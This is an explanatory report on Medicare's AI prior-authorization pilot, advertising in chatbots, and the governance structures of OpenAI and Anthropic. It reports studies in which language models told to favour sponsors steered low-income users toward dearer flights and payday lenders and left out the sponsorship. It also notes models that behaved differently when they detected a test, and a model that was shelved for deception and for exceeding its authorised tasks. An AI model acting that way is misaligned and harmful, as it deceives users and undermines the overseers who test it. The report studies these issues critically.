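| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working by an extended deadline of 5 February | None in the release |

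CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. Virtix has acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

Nobody has published a complete comparison of the companies' denial rates. EFF reports that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. In Texas, 16 per cent of requests remained denied after human review, compared with about 8 per cent in Medicare Advantage nationally. The higher rate in Texas does not prove that the denials were wrong, because CMS chose these services believing that doctors overuse them, and the Medicare Advantage figure covers a much wider range of care.

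The most detailed account of the effect on patients comes from an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. Procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved, and hospitals had hired extra staff for the paperwork. One provider had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. Hospitals earn money from these procedures and dislike the paperwork, so they are not neutral, but the delays they describe match CMS's own complaints.

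### Poor administration or a bad incentive

The records prove that the pilot delayed decisions and that several companies ran it badly, but not that AI or the fee caused wrongful denials.

The fee is a poor explanation for the delays, because a company earns nothing from a request it has not answered. About a month before the pilot began, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS refused to postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the system was ready, a plan that would have cost it fees. Companies can still save money by employing too few reviewers, which is a financial motive for delay unrelated to the fee.

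The fee is a more plausible explanation for Virtix's denials, but there are others. Virtix's software may have misread records, or doctors new to the process may have left out documents. The guide allows a company to deny a request for technical errors, and if the request contains the basic billing details, that denial can earn the same fee as denying a useless treatment. Many of the requests may also have failed Medicare's coverage rules.

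CMS could estimate how many denials were wrong by having clinicians with no stake in the result review a random sample. It already audits the companies and may have an estimate, but it controls whether anyone else sees the findings, like the ministry that commissioned Eticas's child-welfare audit. CMS could measure the effect of the fee by paying some companies a flat rate per review and comparing their decisions with those of companies paid from the savings. It could also test the software's effect by having clinicians judge some cases without seeing the software's recommendation. Reviewers with a long queue of requests may rely too heavily on a recommended denial, as British police officers sometimes did on a face match.

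### The case for reviewing these treatments

Doctors have a conflict of interest too. Original Medicare pays them for each service, so they can earn more by giving patients treatment they do not need. An unnecessary implant or injection costs the patient money and carries a risk of infection or other complications.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) makes the case for the pilot by citing an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasteful and a study linking health care providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients. Neither figure is specific to the 13 services. A closer estimate is that Original Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022. Even the higher figure is less than 0.6 per cent of Medicare's total spending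 in 2023.

Earlier programmes offer better support for prior authorization. After Original Medicare introduced it for eyelid surgery, botulinum toxin injections and three other kinds of outpatient procedure, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. When Medicare did the same for regular ambulance trips, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Ordinary contractors who were not paid from the savings ran the reviews in those programmes, so the results do not show that reviewers need a share of the savings.

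The pilot has reduced treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent in the pilot states relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data include patients with other insurance, whom WISeR does not cover, so the fall among Original Medicare patients was probably larger. If Original Medicare patients made up half of those receiving injections and nobody else's care changed, their injections would have fallen by about 30 per cent.

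Delay could account for part of this. If the pilot had pushed every Original Medicare patient's procedure back by a month, about a sixth of those procedures would have fallen outside the six-month count even if none had been refused. Figures for the second half of 2026 will help show how much delay contributed, because a constant delay reduces the count only once. They won't show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it.

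The savings may also be small. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect in the first year, because skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services. That spending has grown mostly because of higher prices, which prior authorization does not directly affect. CMS has changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, which should reduce spending on them even without the pilot.

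### Who can challenge a denial

The published results don't break down approvals, delays or reversals by patients' race, income, disability or language. CMS planned to collect overall figures, such as the number of approvals and denials, the time each decision took and how often companies reversed their own decisions. Olsen (2026) reports in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democrats in Congress asked CMS in June for more data.

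Under these rules, some patients are probably less able than others to challenge a denial. A resubmission depends on the doctor's staff, so patients of small practices without spare office workers are probably at a disadvantage. Those practices may also struggle to get an exemption, since a doctor who has made fewer than ten requests can't qualify, even if all were approved. A formal appeal requires somebody to risk the cost of the procedure. The doctor may ask the patient to agree to pay if Medicare refuses, which is easier for someone with savings. People with dementia or poor English may need help even to understand the denial letter.

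The approval requirement can also mean extra trips for patients who live far from their clinics. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for injections to treat his back pain. On one trip he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later for the injection. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt. He hadn't gone when CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reported his case in June.

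If CMS starts publishing results by group, reversal rates alone could mislead. Suppose a company wrongly denies 100 requests in each of two groups. If patients and doctors get 60 denials reversed in the first group and 10 in the second, the company will seem to have made six times as many mistakes about the first group. It will also keep 90 fees from the second group and only 40 from the first, so it earns more by denying people who are less able to object. Random audits of denials in each group would avoid this misleading comparison.

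### Congress and the pilot's future

In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO decided it was a rule because it effectively moved decisions on these treatments from ordinary contractors to companies that use different technology and have a financial interest in savings. That move could change which claims Medicare pays. GAO did not need to show that it had, and called the actual effect on coverage "unclear".

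Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a resolution to repeal the pilot, but the Senate voted 50–46 in July against taking it up. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. Opposition had been broader in the House, where the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill in June that would have cut off the pilot's funding. That bill stalled, and a temporary spending law has kept WISeR running.

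CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. An internal plan from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A delay of several weeks could do far more harm to patients who need these services than to those waiting for a knee operation. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to block the money. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January, but a repeal would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

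## Advertising in chatbots

A company that sells advertising in a chatbot earns money when people see or click on an ad, whether or not the ad is good for them. This conflict of interest is less direct than that of the Medicare reviewers, who earn a fee when a denial stands. Payments from advertisers could still change the chatbot's advice, or harmful ads could reach people who are short of money.

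### Who sees the ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users. Ads appear on the Free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. In the US, advertisers can also reach people who use ChatGPT without logging in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

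Google shows ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them. Microsoft shows ads alongside Copilot's answers but keeps the two separate, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Search Engine Land reported that in March 2026 Google's Gemini chatbot and Anthropic's Claude had no ads, though Google had not ruled them out.

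OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will be clearly labeled, appear separately from the answer and not influence it. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not users' conversations. OpenAI also said that during the test it would show no ads to users it believed were under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health or politics.

OpenAI picks each ad in an auction that weighs bids by how relevant the ad is to the conversation. In the textbook version, a meal-kit company that bids $3 a click with a relevance score of 0.8 gets 2.4 points, and a supermarket that bids $4 with a score of 0.5 gets 2.0. The meal-kit company wins and pays $2.50 a click, just enough to match the supermarket's points. The model that writes the answer doesn't need any information about the auction.

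Outsiders have checked some of these promises. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts through ChatGPT and saw ads on 26 per cent of them, always below the answer, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. In 96 per cent of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source, according to SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. This fits OpenAI's promise, but the evidence is weak because it does not show how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had not advertised.

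SE Ranking also found ads on 29 per cent of healthcare prompts. Some of those prompts may have been about products that OpenAI does not consider sensitive, and OpenAI had said it would expand as its safeguards improved. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the original promise.

### Seven kinds of conflict

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what can happen when the model does know who is paying. They told 23 models to promote sponsors and recorded how the models treated customers. Their categories draw on advertising regulation and on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as is needed but no more. The experiments cover seven ways of letting a customer down:

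- recommending an expensive sponsored product over a cheaper alternative
- bringing up a sponsored product when the customer has already chosen another
- describing the sponsored product more favourably without good reason
- leaving out its price
- leaving out the fact that it is sponsored
- promoting a service for a task the model can do itself
- recommending a sponsored product that is likely to harm the customer.

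### The sponsored flight

In the first experiment, the model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking website, with instructions to favour three named sponsoring airlines. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two economy flights. The sponsored flight cost between 1,200 and 1,500, and the other between 500 and 699. At the midpoints of these ranges, the sponsored flight costs 2.25 times as much, though the paper calls it "almost twice as expensive".

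Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83 per cent of the time, averaged over all types of customer. Most models recommended it less often to customers who seemed to have low incomes, but 8 of the 23 still recommended it to them more than half the time. Only Gemini 3 Pro (0 per cent) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27 per cent) stayed below 30 per cent for this group. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Larger models treated customers much better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the other four.

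### Apparent income and reasoning

Wu and colleagues signalled income through the customer's circumstances, such as being a neurosurgeon or working full-time in fast food. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed better off.

This difference widened when the model reasoned through the problem before answering. Reasoning raised the rate for apparently high-income customers by an average of 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10.4. The rate for low-income customers fell by an average of 9.0 points, but the margin of error was 10.5, so the average effect could be zero.

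These customers differed in more than income. The better-off ones were flying to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the others had a family emergency or some other urgent problem. A model may have been responding to the reason for the trip. A follow-up experiment dealt with part of this difficulty by stating how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. Wu and colleagues fitted the results to this formula:

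log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the sponsor divided by the chance that it does not. The baseline is α, while β measures how strongly the model responds to the customer's loss and γ how strongly it responds to the company's gain. For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the baseline was a 33 per cent chance, and β was 0.81 and γ 0.35 per standard deviation. From that baseline, the chance falls to 18 per cent if the customer's loss grows by one standard deviation, and rises to 41 per cent if the commission does instead.

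Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They seem to have favoured sponsors mainly because they were instructed to, not to pursue revenue. Even so, models recommended the more expensive flight 21 per cent of the time on average when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 32 per cent of the time when the customer could afford neither.

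### What customers were not told

In the second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. The table shows results with reasoning, first for low-income and then for high-income customers. The last three columns are shares of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Mentioned sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Left out sponsorship | Left out price |
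|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% | 0% / 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% / 64% | 16% / 25% | 52% / 45% | 9% / 3% |
| Qwen3 Next | 55% / 31% | 55% / 77% | 61% / 76% | 29% / 0% |
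| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% / 31% | 11% / 16% | 83% / 96% | 6% / 13% |

Across all models and conditions, answers that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time and the price 21 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, but they measured only what was missing from the answers and did not instruct the models to disclose anything. GPT-4o judged the wording of the answers. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight.

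Claude 4.5 Opus looks worst on disclosure when only conversations that mentioned the sponsored flight are counted, although it never described that flight more favourably. The ranking changes when all conversations are counted. Among low-income customers, GPT-5.1 mentioned the flight without disclosing the sponsorship in 79 per cent of conversations, Claude in 56 per cent and Grok in 38 per cent. Claude's figure is uncertain because the share of low-income customers to whom it mentioned the flight is 28 per cent in the paper's text but twice that in its table.

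Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Next mentioned the sponsored flight more often to low-income customers, the opposite of the usual pattern. An average across models therefore would not reliably show whether a particular assistant treats low-income customers fairly.

### Homework help and payday loans

The third experiment used a milder instruction, to promote sponsors when the model believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit". When a user asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsored study service in 47 per cent of answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 per cent, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 per cent and GPT-5.1 in none.

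Other users were short of money for expenses such as rent or a younger brother's insulin. The sponsors were two payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans that can trap borrowers in debt. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested them in at most 1 per cent of answers. The other nine models in this test suggested them in at least 60 per cent of answers, and some did so in 100 per cent.

The loan result is more worrying than the flight result because a model could have followed its instructions without mentioning the lenders. Claude promoted the study services but not the loans, so it was not ignoring all sponsors.

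### Real ads in ChatGPT

In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied the ads that ChatGPT shows. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, and ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. The conversations produced 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

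Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. Because this effect compounds, the odds in a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 lower would be about 2.7 times as high (between 2.1 and 3.5 times, given the rounding of the published figure). If ads appeared in 2 per cent of conversations in the richer neighbourhood, they would appear in about 5 per cent in the poorer one.

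The researchers found no significant effect of race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out. They also could not say why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted more ads. A smaller audit of TikTok, *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), used phone price as a stand-in for income. It also found more ads on cheaper phones, but with only 24 accounts the difference was not significant.

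Among real users the gap is probably wider than in the simulation, because people with more money can pay for a plan without ads.

### Why the two studies differ

Wu and colleagues found that models usually promoted the sponsor more strongly to richer customers, while Lurie's team found that poorer users saw more ads. The results are compatible because the studies measured different parts of a system. Wu's team measured what a model recommends when instructed to favour a sponsor. Lurie's team measured how often an auction places an ad under an answer that, as far as anyone knows, the advertiser did not influence.

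Both effects could occur in a chatbot that mixed advertising into its answers. Suppose sponsors paid to influence 5 per cent of poorer users' conversations and 2 per cent of richer users', and the model recommended the sponsor in 50 per cent of those conversations with poorer users and 65 per cent of those with richer users. Poorer users would then receive a sponsored recommendation in 2.5 per cent of all their conversations and richer users in 1.3 per cent, even though the model recommended the sponsor to poorer users at a lower rate when a sponsor had paid. The same overpayment would also hurt poorer users more. At the midpoint fares, the sponsored flight costs an extra 750, which a neurosurgeon can afford more easily than a fast-food worker.

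### How far the experiment applies

The experiment is not evidence that ChatGPT favours advertisers. OpenAI promises to keep advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers, but Wu and colleagues put the sponsors' names in the model's instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions, so some of the behaviour is ordinary instruction-following. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

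A closer match would be an assistant that a travel site or shop builds on another company's model. Expedia and Booking.com both launched such assistants in 2023. Businesses like these write their assistants' instructions, which customers normally can't see. Wu and colleagues therefore want websites, as well as model developers, to be responsible for what their chatbots recommend. The study has no evidence that Expedia or Booking.com tells its assistant to favour sponsors.

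A traveller might reasonably pay more for a better airline or an earlier arrival, but this matters less for the flights in the experiment than for ordinary shopping. All the flights left New York within an hour and a half of each other and arrived within about two and a quarter hours of each other, and all but one had a single stop. The researchers also picked the sponsors at random, so the sponsored flight was no better on average, and even a rich customer who didn't mind the extra cost would typically get nothing for it.

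### Does advertising pay for free access?

OpenAI argues that ads help keep ChatGPT free, which matters most to people who can't afford a subscription. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports a poll of 409 users of AI answer services, 83 per cent of whom said they would keep using free versions with ads. People do not always do what they tell pollsters, but the preference is plausible.

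At the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this comes to at most about a dollar per user per year. The ad business was six months old and had not reached every country, so its revenue could grow a great deal.

Free access is a good reason to accept clearly labelled ads beneath an answer, but a poor reason to accept biased advice. In Wu's follow-up experiment, the highest commission was 20 per cent. At that rate and the midpoint fares, the website would earn 270 from a sponsored ticket that costs the customer 750 more. The customer would do better to pay the website 270 and take the cheaper flight.

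### Matching remedies to problems

Labels disclose sponsorship that would otherwise be hidden. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people used a chatbot that included product ads in its answers, and once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and trusted the answers less. The Wu results suggest that a company should not rely on the model to label ads, because even Claude 4.5 Opus usually left the label out. Ordinary software can add one every time. However, a label does not make the sponsored flight cheaper, and it helps little if the customer cannot easily compare prices.

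Separating ads from answers deals with biased recommendations more directly, since a model without information about who the sponsors are cannot follow an instruction to favour them. However, the company can later end this separation. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) questions whether voluntary safeguards will survive once advertising is central to OpenAI's business. Separation also doesn't prevent ads for harmful products. A payday lender could buy the space below an excellent answer about overdue rent, so the company also needs rules about which products it will advertise and beside which topics.

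Where a business puts sponsors into the model's instructions, users depend more on the model's training to protect them. Claude's refusal to suggest payday loans shows that a model can decline to promote some products. Adding an instruction to act only in the customer's interest is less dependable. It helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time. However, a developer that can train a model to put users first can also train it to favour advertisers, and then no written instruction would reveal the bias.

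Only outside tests can show whether a company keeps its promises. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot tell whether a company has subtly tuned its chatbot's answers to favour a product. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of user trust, but users who never notice a bias have no reason to lose trust.

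An auditor could ask a chatbot for product advice before and after a company starts advertising, and compare any change in how often it recommends the company with the change for similar companies that do not advertise. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 13 per cent in how often ChatGPT recommends a brand, the auditor would need about 1,800 answers from each period, and more to allow for changes in the comparison group.

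The auditor would also have to use the same product as the public. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) found that the websites ChatGPT cited in its public version overlapped by only 12 per cent on average with those it cited through the API, the connection that programmers use. Recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a request. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79 per cent of answers that recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini, so a hidden bias in ChatGPT's recommendations could be especially persuasive.

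None of these remedies would change who sees the most ads. OpenAI could measure the disparity by comparing how often ads appear in richer and poorer neighbourhoods, separately for each plan. Publishing the results would show whether the pattern in 91 simulated accounts also holds for real users, and how much of it comes from the auction rather than from richer people paying to avoid ads.

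## Investors and public purpose at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI could decide at any time to let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, so users depend on whoever controls the company. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say they work to benefit humanity, and both need vast sums from investors. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 stock market listing and a private share sale alongside it. Each company has tried to limit investors' power over its board. A charitable foundation controls OpenAI, while a trust and the founders divide control of Anthropic.

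### Whom a public benefit corporation answers to

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, which seek profit but also state a public purpose in their founding documents. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Directors of ordinary Delaware companies have less freedom. In July 2026 the state's Court of Chancery held that they must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", according to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*.

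Directors meet the duty to balance if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and have not chosen something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't normally count as a conflict. A board could therefore give profit far more weight than safety, or far less, without breaking the law.

The reporting rules are also light. At least every two years, the company must tell its stockholders what its public benefit goals are, how it measures progress and how well it has done. The board chooses the goals and the measures. Unless the company's own rules say otherwise, it doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it. It also doesn't have to report results by group, so a developer could describe great benefits to humanity without mentioning that its chatbot protects English speakers better than Vietnamese speakers.

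Members of the public cannot enforce the purpose. The law states that directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, but since the listing, twenty investors with $100,000 of shares each could bring a case. They would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, or that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest.

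Someone injured by a chatbot's advice can sue under ordinary law, such as negligence or product liability law, but can't ask a court to hold the company to its promise to benefit humanity.

### OpenAI's foundation and the rule on safety

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit founded to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits everyone. It later raised money through a for-profit arm, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the version they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation.

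OpenAI's foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, but its control comes from a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove every director. The company also needs the foundation's consent to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

The two attorneys general had this leverage because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Their most important condition, in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

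The rule replaces the three-way balance for these decisions. Suppose a month's delay would cost OpenAI $500 million and remove a small risk of serious harm. Ordinary directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the money against the risk and choose either. OpenAI's directors have to ignore the stockholders' loss. But the memorandum does not define a safety issue, so a board might treat a release date as a business matter. A director could also use the mission to justify considering money, by arguing that revenue pays for beneficial research or that a delay would help a less careful rival.

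The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he attends its meetings and receives the same information as the directors. Most releases don't depend on the committee. An internal group assesses the risks, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

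OpenAI also agreed to report publicly on its mission every year and to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission. The notice doesn't give the attorney general power to block the change. But the attorney general can enforce OpenAI's commitments by taking a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco, which an ordinary citizen can't do.

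In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Delaware had asked that, within a year, at least two foundation directors have no seat on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano now meet that description. Many of the other directors still serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has its own reason to care about profit. If a release raised OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation's stake would gain $2.6 billion, which it could spend on charity.

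### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic was never a charity and made no comparable deal with an attorney general. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes the company's structure, including its five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
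| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its single share lets it choose four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though the founders helped select the first trustees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees as of October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman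 of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The trust had four of the seven board seats, but one of them was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Its appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, one short of a majority. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trust's influence on daily decisions is also indirect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who disliked a planned release would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them.

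The founders' share determines who fills the other three seats and the outcome of most other stockholder votes. If a majority of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the number of founders still in the joint company has been below three for 90 days.

The founders' share of the stock is much smaller than their share of the votes. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together about 10 per cent of the company. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion and the group with half the votes and 2 per cent of the stock. They would still have a great deal to gain from a higher share price, though less than they do now.

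### How others could change the trust

The trust has no expiry date, but others can limit or change its power. Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Lawyers quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. They also wrote that the company and groups of large, long-term stockholders could enforce the trust's terms. The agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders couldn't check how large the supermajority had to be.

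Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust under the new structure. Public investors alone cannot, which protects the trust from a campaign by shareholders who want more profit, but not from the people it is supposed to oversee. Employees own stock too, so a trustee who wanted to delay a profitable model might face opposition from both employees and investors.

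Anthropic has also planned for the loss of either special share. If the trust's share passed to someone not committed to the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. After the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a sudden takeover of the board harder.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. In their letter, the founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Investors who have read this will find it harder to complain if the company does so again.

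The company also discloses weaknesses in its oversight. Its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring doesn't cover every use, and it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will slow the development of the most advanced AI only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

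Investors without votes can still have influence. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in November and has offered another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it the money to pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its stock. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the company needs revenue to meet them regardless of who elects its directors.

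### Decisions that cost money

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest power and fired Altman, the chief executive. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. The episode shows that a board's legal right to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if the staff would leave with him, though it doesn't prove that a board would lose a fight over a dangerous model.

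In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

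This is evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release after a bad safety result, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of its structure. Jain's explanation does not establish whether the foundation's committee, Altman or the safety staff made the decision. A company without a foundation might have decided the same way, because businesses don't want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may also have lost little, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

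Anthropic made a comparable decision in April 2026, when it gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The founders say this cost substantial revenue. The restricted release also advertised the model's power and let large organisations try it early. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it explained that month in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The founders were in charge throughout and supported the restriction, so the decision did not test the trust's independence.

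Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a clearer case of principle conflicting with revenue. The company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and risked losing government business. Again, management made this decision, and nobody has shown that the trust had to insist on it.

A foundation or trust would find it harder to correct a fault that customers like. Gadinis points out that a less constrained chatbot is more engaging, which raises advertising income. If it overruled management to remove a popular but harmful feature, that would be much stronger evidence of its power than a decision management already favoured.

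### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders need information to judge any of these decisions, and Gadinis regards monitoring as Anthropic's weakest point, because companies that discover a failure often hide it. Both companies have responded by giving outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

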